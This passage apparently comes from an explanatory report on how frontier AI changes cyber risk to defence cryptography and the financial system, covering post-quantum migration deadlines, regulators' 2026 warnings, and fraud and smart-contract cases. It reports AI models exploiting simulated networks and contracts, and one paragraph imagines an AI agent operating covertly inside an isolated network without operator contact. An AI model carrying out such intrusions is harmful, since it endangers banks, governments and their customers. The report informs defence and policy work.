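Suppose a defence ministry's plans must stay secret for 25 years, the ministry needs 4 years to switch to new cryptography, and an opponent will be able to break the old cryptography in 10 years. If the ministry sends a file just before it switches at the end of 2030, the opponent can read it in 2036, 19 years too early. A login code that expires after five minutes would be safe under the same assumptions. An intelligence agency can therefore have reason to worry even when there is "no immediate threat" to most people.

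Switching sooner protects future messages but not the copies an opponent already has. If the ministry finished switching in mid-2027 instead, it would avoid another three and a half years of exposed messages.

AI also makes z harder to predict. Governments used to base their estimates mainly on quantum computers, which could solve the problems behind RSA much faster than ordinary computers. Building them takes large laboratories and many years, so outsiders can follow some of the progress. But a mathematical discovery can come suddenly, and whoever makes it can keep it secret. Whitehouse would not say whether an attacker would need a quantum computer to use the new discovery.

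### The move to post-quantum standards

Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers but relies on different mathematical problems, which cryptographers expect to be hard even for quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI say the new US standards don't have the weaknesses they found.

*NSA Releases Future Quantum-Resistant Algorithm Requirements for National Security Systems* (2022) sets out the agency's plan for moving to quantum-resistant encryption on networks that hold classified information or are otherwise critical to military and intelligence work. On 2 December 2026, the NSA told the owners of these networks to "immediately accelerate" the move, list the public-key algorithms they use and identify equipment they can't update (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). From 1 January 2027, newly bought systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms,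 which matters because hardware bought today may stay in use for many years.

An executive order from June 2026 sets the wider federal deadlines. Matishak and Martin report that agencies must switch their most important systems by 2030 for key exchange and by 2031 for digital signatures, and the rest by 2035. Otto gives 2030 as the deadline for the whole switch. Replacing key exchange first makes sense because an opponent who breaks it later can read old messages. Forging a signature later doesn't reveal earlier messages, though it could let an attacker pass off malware as a genuine update.

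Britain agreed with the US assessment but kept its own timetable, which calls for organisations to switch their highest-priority systems to post-quantum encryption by the end of 2030. Whitehouse said some people had treated the dates as optional, but "These aren't optional." About 70% of British internet traffic already uses post-quantum encryption, he said, and people whose devices update automatically will get it without doing anything. The remaining work is harder because it includes old equipment and specialised systems that don't update themselves.

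On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on lattices, the mathematics behind two of the main post-quantum standards. The attack has no practical use, but Anthropic said it was "somewhat less confident" in the two standards over the long run. NIST (2026), the US agency that issues the standards, assessed the work and remains confident in them.

The switch still makes sense, since the old methods have a confirmed weakness and the new ones have only a theoretical problem. But organisations may have to switch again. Many web services already combine an old and a new method, so an attacker has to break both. If each had a 10% chance of failing within ten years, and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be 1%. But the failures may not be independent, because the same advances in AI could expose weaknesses in both methods. Organisations that know where they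 use each algorithm and can replace it quickly will cope better with the next discovery.

### States on both sides

The NSA protects American secrets and tries to read other countries' messages. Five of the six officials who signed the Five Eyes warning each lead the defensive arm of an electronic spying agency, so they know unusually well what attackers can do. But their agencies may also be able to use a flaw that endangers their own country's networks to spy on other countries.

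The United States has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose a security flaw or keep it for intelligence work. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) argues that the process's "scales are tilted" and that NIST, not the NSA, should speak for the government on cryptography. It also urges the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak publicly, because people without solid information tend to panic and make expensive mistakes.

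The companies can reasonably defend their secrecy, because if they published their methods now, opponents could use them before most organisations had switched. But secrecy helps only until someone else makes the same discovery. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, though they haven't said whether they found the same ones. Other countries' laboratories are also building strong models.

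Soghoian, citing Reuters, writes that the NSA has stopped AI companies' work on cryptography and proposed rules for future research. Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. A pause might keep a dangerous method from leaking, but it could leave defenders unaware of a weakness that an opponent has already found.

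The Chinese-linked espionage campaign of 2025 and Microsoft's reports about ARTEX suggest that states already use AI in attacks. The NCSC expects China and Russia to use it "routinely" in their cyber operations by 2028, and China may already be close to doing so. Using the same software as criminals also makes a state harder to identify, because investigators have fewer distinctive tools to recognise it by.

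The public record contains much less about Western states' attacks. Most of the reports come from American and British companies and agencies, which have little reason to expose their own governments' operations, so this scarcity is not evidence that Western states use AI less. China's intelligence chief has also warned about frontier AI, so both sides appear to see themselves as targets.

### How far separate networks help

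Military secrets may be safer than the experts' ranking suggests, mainly because governments keep classified networks apart from the internet. An agent that scans millions of machines for a forgotten password can't reach those networks from the internet. Even on Zero Energy, the models began with some access to the network. An attacker may need an insider or a tampered device to get even that much access to a well-separated network.

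But much sensitive material is kept outside those networks. Contractors design weapons and store technical documents on their own systems, and the NSA addressed its December guidance to them as well. Personnel records, travel bookings and supply orders are often unclassified, yet together they can reveal where a unit is going. If the defence ministry keeps such records at Tarnfield, the invented hosting company, an intruder there could learn a unit's destination without breaking into a classified machine.

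Someone also has to bring software updates into an isolated network, and a malicious version could come with them. If staff check every update carefully, known flaws stay unpatched for longer. An agent that gets inside this way might not be able to contact its operators, so it would need to carry a small model or follow fixed instructions. The lack of contact makes it difficult to send stolen data out, but the agent might still cause damage.

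Keeping networks separate offers the least protection against weak cryptography. Military bases and embassies have to communicate over long distances, often through cables and satellites that other countries can tap. Encryption separates their messages from other traffic, so an opponent that can break it can read them without entering the network.

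## Finance: shared suppliers, payment fraud and confidence

In November 2026 the European Central Bank (ECB) said that no cyber incident had yet become a crisis for the euro area's whole banking system. But central banks and financial watchdogs warned several times that year that AI could make such a crisis more likely, mainly because many banks rely on the same few technology suppliers. Fraud already costs people and companies billions of dollars a year. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup paid criminals about $25 million after a video call with faked colleagues.

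Attacks on financial institutions can do wider damage than fraud against their customers. A criminal who tricks a customer into sending money may take a family's savings, but the bank keeps working. An intruder who shuts down a payment system can stop thousands of companies from paying wages, even without stealing anything.

### How an intrusion could spread

Suppose Tarnfield, the invented hosting company, runs the payment software of ten banks, and an intruder locks its servers with ransomware. All ten banks lose the software at once, although nobody attacked them directly. Sharing a host makes the banks' outages happen together, but doesn't necessarily make them more frequent for each bank. If every host has a 1% chance of a serious outage each year, each bank has one outage a century on average, whether or not it shares a host. Ten banks with separate hosts would have an outage about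 once a decade, nearly always at a single bank, while ten banks sharing a host would all have one together about once a century.

Payments between banks fail next. A bank normally uses the money it receives during the day to cover its payments. Suppose a bank with no connection to Tarnfield starts the day with €1 billion, expects to receive €9 billion and has to pay €9.5 billion. If a third of its receipts come from the ten affected banks, €3 billion doesn't arrive and it is €2.5 billion short. It has to borrow the money or delay its own payments, which passes the shortage on to others.

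Something similar happened on a small scale in November 2023, when ransomware hit the US brokerage arm of ICBC, China's largest bank. The brokerage could not settle some trades in US government bonds, and ICBC had to provide money to cover what the brokerage temporarily owed.

If the disruption lasts, firms may no longer know what they own. A fund that can't confirm which of its trades went through can't value its positions, and its lenders can't tell whether it is still solvent. The lenders may demand more collateral or refuse to lend, which forces the fund to sell assets and pushes prices down. Altered records are worse than missing ones, because they may go unnoticed until the backups contain the same errors.

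Finally, depositors may try to withdraw their money. A bank that holds €50 billion in deposits and can quickly raise €10 billion can survive withdrawals of 15% of deposits, but not 25%. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Risk Register describes a worst case in which an attack overwrites the data on financial firms' hard drives, repairs take years, and many people withdraw their money because they no longer trust their account balances.

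Authorities can interrupt this chain. A central bank can lend to banks that are short of cash, and a payment system can stay open late to clear a backlog. But a central bank lends against collateral, so it needs trustworthy records of what each bank owns.

AI changes the start of the chain, the attacks themselves, more than the later steps. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that monitors risks to the whole financial system, explains in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) that the system has stayed stable partly because attacks have rarely succeeded and seldom overlapped. It adds that if attacks become cheaper and easier to coordinate, more of them will happen at the same time.

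Overlaps increase much faster than attacks do. If an average of λ banks are out of action on any given day, and the attacks are independent, the chance that at least three are out on the same day is:

$$P = 1 - e^{-\lambda}\left(1 + \lambda + \frac{\lambda^2}{2}\right)$$

With an average of 0.1 banks, this happens about once every 18 years, but five times as many successful attacks would make it happen about every 70 days. Shared suppliers would make overlaps even more frequent.

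### The official warnings of 2026

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 countries created after the 2008 crisis, gave the most prominent warning. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, who is also governor of the Bank of England, wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors in late August. The FSB (2026) press release uses the phrase "most immediate concern" in a passage about frontier AI, where it seems to mean that hacking is the most urgent of the problems AI raises. Martin gives the phrase a broader meaning, reporting that the letter called the cyber risk from frontier AI the "most immediate concern" facing the global financial system. The release also warns about investors' borrowing, government debt and high share prices.

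In November, Christine Lagarde, the ECB's president, called AI-amplified cyber threats her biggest immediate concern for global finance, according to EconoTimes' *Lagarde Says AI-Amplified Cyber Threat Is Her Biggest Concern for Finance* (2026).

Bailey wrote that frontier AI may change the "speed, scale and economics of cyber risk", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*. He told firms to prepare for several of them failing at once, or for the failure of a supplier they share, and to be able to restore their systems from "bare metal", meaning on empty machines. The press release gives no figures and no probability for such failures.

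In July, the Bank of England's financial policy committee concluded that recent advances in AI had increased risks to financial stability, according to the Bank's summary (Bank of England, 2026). The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) adds that unequal access to AI contributes to the problem. UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade body, interprets the message as saying that cyber risk isn't new but that AI could leave banks less time to fix flaws and cause more disruption. In a letter to a member of parliament, the Bank's governor cited evidence that models can complete longer and more complex software tasks.

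The ESRB went further than the others, writing that attackers have a "decisive short to medium-term advantage" and that no fully effective set of protections exists. Its main reason is that banks have to test patches before installing them on critical systems, so even a bank that does everything right may be unable to fix a flaw in time. The ESRB also issued a formal warning, and on the same day the ECB wrote to the chief executives of large euro area banks with its expectations.

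A defender has to protect every system all the time, while an attacker needs only one way in. A tool that makes it easier to search for weaknesses can therefore favour attackers even if both sides adopt it equally fast, according to *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a July paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks.

The BIS paper estimates that a complete attack using 100 million tokens would cost $5,000–10,000 with Claude Mythos Preview, about a fifth as much with other leading models and $50–100 with the cheapest. AISI paid only about $85 for a run of that length with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Developers charge less for text that a model rereads, which may explain the difference. If so, the BIS paper overstates what the strongest models cost an attacker.

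Aldasoro and colleagues also count newly published critical flaws. There were about 7 a day in 2018–21, 10 a day in 2022–25 and almost 20 a day in the seven weeks after 1 April 2026. They warn that the increase partly reflects growth in the software industry and in the number of people looking for flaws. The count also covers all software, so it doesn't show how many of the flaws were in systems that banks use.

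The ECB's *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (Wendelborn and colleagues, 2026) followed in November. It combines attack records, test results and prices, according to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026). The paper found that Chinese models had matched Mythos on simpler hacking tests within four months, but that only the most advanced models could do the harder ones. It predicts that defenders will be at a disadvantage in the near term because they pay for the best models and must follow rules that slow their decisions.

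| Source | Evidence it uses | What it expects or imagines |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England, July | AISI's tests | Less time to fix flaws, more disruption |
| ESRB, July | AISI's tests, banks' reliance on shared suppliers | Attackers ahead for now; three imaginary crises |
| Aldasoro and colleagues, July | AISI's tests, prices, counts of flaws and breaches | Costs that may favour attackers |
| FSB, August | None in its press release | Several firms failing at once |
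| ECB, as reported by EconoTimes, November | Test results, prices, attack records | Attacks that spread through suppliers and lost confidence |

These warnings are not fully independent, because the three July publications all rely on AISI's tests of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. An error in those tests would affect all three. The tests measure what models can do on simulated company networks, not on bank systems. But the publications may understate what models can do now, because they came out before OpenAI's Astra models solved AISI's much harder Zero Energy network.

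### Three imaginary crises

The ESRB describes three scenarios, and stresses that it doesn't consider them forecasts or attach any probability to them.

In the mildest scenario, criminals use AI to rob small banks, investment firms and cryptocurrency companies. Most banks lose little and only one fails, but several cryptocurrency firms go bankrupt. No single attack threatens the financial system, but the repeated losses lead customers of small banks to move their deposits to larger ones. Rating agencies also downgrade the small banks, which makes it more expensive for them to borrow.

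In the second scenario, foreign intelligence services use AI to establish themselves inside most large EU banks and financial authorities within three months. Payments continue as normal, but the banks slowly lose business to foreign competitors who know their plans, and may not find out why. The intrusion would be hard to detect, though AI agents' noisy behaviour would cause attackers more trouble here than in any other scenario.

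In the third scenario, a hostile state deliberately tries to cause a crisis. It gains access to a frontier model and uses it to break into payment, clearing and settlement systems. The state disables several of these systems at once, spreads false stories to frighten the public, and leaks the model so that criminals join in. Financial firms can seldom switch to another provider of these systems, so the damage is severe.

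For this to happen, the state has to have access to a model, intelligence agencies have to misjudge the state's intentions, the intruders have to stay hidden in several systems, the backup arrangements have to fail and the false stories have to work. If each of these five conditions had a 50% chance, given the ones before it, the full scenario would have a probability of about 3%. A more limited version, such as one payment system failing for two days, would need fewer of them.

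### What incidents and stress tests show

Incident records are more reassuring. Malicious acts caused a relatively small share of major cyber incidents at euro area banks from early 2025 to the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026). Most of the major incidents had limited effects. The ECB cites NotPetya, destructive software that spread around the world in 2017, as one of the few real examples of a major cyber crisis.

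The records support the concern about suppliers. About one in five cyber incidents at euro area banks started at an outside provider. *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026) attributes to suppliers about a third of the IT failures reported under DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance. Much of the banks' outsourcing also goes to a few large companies outside the EU.

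If most disruptions are accidents, AI could cause more of them by making banks rush to install patches. Suppose each patch has a 0.1% chance of breaking an important system. A bank that installs 10 patches a month has about a 1% chance of an outage that month, and one that installs 50 has about a 5% chance. The ESRB gives the example of a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024, which involved no attacker but may have cost the largest US companies more than $5 billion.

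The public data on attacks are less useful for finance. The ECB relied on a European database that records politically motivated attacks and attacks on critical infrastructure but leaves out many ransomware cases. Its rules were also broadened in February 2023, which may explain part of the later increase.

In 2024 the ECB ran a stress test of 109 banks, using a scenario in which an attack had got past every preventive measure and damaged the databases of their core systems. Some of the banks also had to carry out a real recovery test. The ECB found that banks had plans for response and recovery but needed to improve them. Each bank dealt only with its own damage, so the exercise was a better test of individual recovery than of a crisis that spreads from one bank to another. It also took place before AI agents could complete attacks on simulated company networks.

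In the ECB's latest annual review of banks, supervisors found weaknesses in cyber security or other IT at 92% of lenders and gave nearly three-quarters of them poor scores (Walker, 2026, *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*). A weakness may be anything from an incomplete list of suppliers to an unpatched server, so the 92% doesn't show how many banks an attacker could easily enter. The poor scores are more worrying, because they reflect a judgement of how serious the problems are.

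### Payment fraud

Americans reported $16.6 billion in losses from internet crime to the FBI in 2024. Business email compromise accounted for $2.8 billion of this across about 21,400 complaints, an average of roughly $129,000 each. British banks reported that criminals stole about £1.17 billion through payment fraud that year. Criminals tricked victims into sending about £450 million of that themselves.

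These totals don't count frauds that used AI separately. Victims seldom know whether a person or a model wrote the message that fooled them, and listeners in experiments often fail to recognise a cloned voice, so any figure for AI fraud depends heavily on what victims noticed. As with intrusions, even an accurate count would overstate AI's contribution, because some of the frauds would have succeeded without it.

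The Arup case is clearer, because the deception depended on synthetic video and voices. An employee in the company's Hong Kong office received a message, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain, about a confidential transaction. The employee suspected a scam until a video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and several colleagues, all of whom were fake. The employee then made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, totalling about HK$200 million.

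The criminals didn't break into Arup's computer systems. Hong Kong police believed the criminals had prepared the video in advance from public recordings, so the fake colleagues in it may not have been able to hold a real conversation. A call to the chief financial officer on a known number would probably have exposed the fraud.

### Cryptocurrency platforms and automated contracts

Cryptocurrency attracts thieves because they can move it within minutes and nobody can easily reverse the transfer. In February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, and the FBI blamed North Korea. The hackers had tampered with a supplier's software, so Bybit's staff approved what looked like a routine transfer. The case shows how valuable a supplier's access can be to hackers, but there is no public evidence that the theft depended on AI.

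Researchers have measured AI's ability to attack smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money automatically. Many contracts have public code that a model can read, and a successful exploit takes money immediately, so the model can check whether its attack works. In December 2025, Anthropic reported tests on copies of real contracts in a simulated blockchain. Three models together produced exploits worth $4.6 million against contracts that criminals had attacked after the models' training data ended.

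The more informative test covered 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Two models each found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. For GPT-5, the search cost $3,476, or about $1.22 per contract, which left a theoretical profit of $218. Halving the search cost would have raised that profit to almost $2,000, about nine times as much.

The models in that test are now more than a year old, and their successors are much better at finding flaws. Developers can run the same search on a contract before any money goes into it, at the same low cost. Contracts already in use are harder to protect because their owners often can't change the code.

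### Market manipulation

False news can move prices, though usually not for long. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and reported explosions at the White House. US share prices dropped by about 1% and recovered within minutes. In May 2023, they fell briefly by about 0.3% after a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, probably made with AI, circulated online.

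A manipulator would have to place a bet before the false report and close it before prices recovered. A $10 million bet on a fall would earn about $30,000 before costs if the price dropped 0.3%. Borrowing could multiply the gain, but unusual trades just before a hoax would attract regulators' attention. Smaller companies' shares are easier to move, and AI can supply many fake investors to praise them. These examples show that such hoaxes are possible, but not how much AI adds to a manipulator's profits.

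Stolen information may be worth more than invented news, because an intruder who reads a company's results before publication can trade on a price change that is real and lasting. Stealing it requires hacking skill, so the progress in AISI's tests is more relevant to this threat than progress in making fake videos.

### Banks' protections and their limits

Banks have better defences than most organisations. They spend heavily on security, answer to supervisors and have some of the most mature protection in ENISA's comparison of sectors. They also have money to absorb losses. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) describes ample liquidity and capital and strong profits, and the Bank of England concluded in July that British banks could support households and businesses through stress.

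Liquidity helps a bank meet withdrawals, and capital covers losses from theft, but neither restores a lost record of who owns what. Even a well-funded bank can't help a customer pay rent if it can't process payments, which is one reason the ECB suggests that people keep some cash.

Banks can also block or delay suspicious payments. British banks said they stopped £1.45 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2024, about twice as much as criminals stole that way. Since October 2024 they have been able to hold a suspicious payment for up to three extra days, and they usually have to refund deceived customers up to £85,000. Refunds move the loss from the customer to the bank, and a company such as Arup, which lost far more than £85,000, gets much less help. Fast payments also leave less time for checks.

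Some banks are much less able than others to use these protections. The ESRB points out that some defence costs are fixed, such as licences, specialist staff and dealing with regulators. If a basic programme costs €2 million a year, that is 0.02% of income for a bank that earns €10 billion, but 4% for one that earns €50 million. Smaller institutions have relied on larger banks to share threat information, according to Digital Watch's *Financial institutions increase cyber defences following AI security findings*.

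Access to strong models is also unequal. Developers at first gave access mainly to US institutions. They later included some EU institutions, but several member states still had no access. The US order of June 2026 then briefly cut off EU access to Anthropic's strongest models. The ESRB concludes that EU banks can't count on early access to future models. Attackers who use open-weight models don't need a developer to grant them access.

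Outsourcing can reduce both disadvantages. The ECB notes that a large technology supplier may have early access to the best models and the experts to use them on its customers' behalf. A small bank may therefore be safer with such a supplier than on its own, even though this adds to the number of banks that would fail together.

Banks could also share the cost of protection. Suppose it costs €200,000 to search a widely used payment program for flaws, and the search would save each of 50 banks an average of €100,000. No bank would pay for the search alone, but together they would save €5 million. Aldasoro and colleagues see this as a reason for authorities to coordinate searches and the sharing of results. The IMF's *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (2026) also finds that private firms have too little incentive to manage cyber risk, and calls for governments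 and companies to work together.
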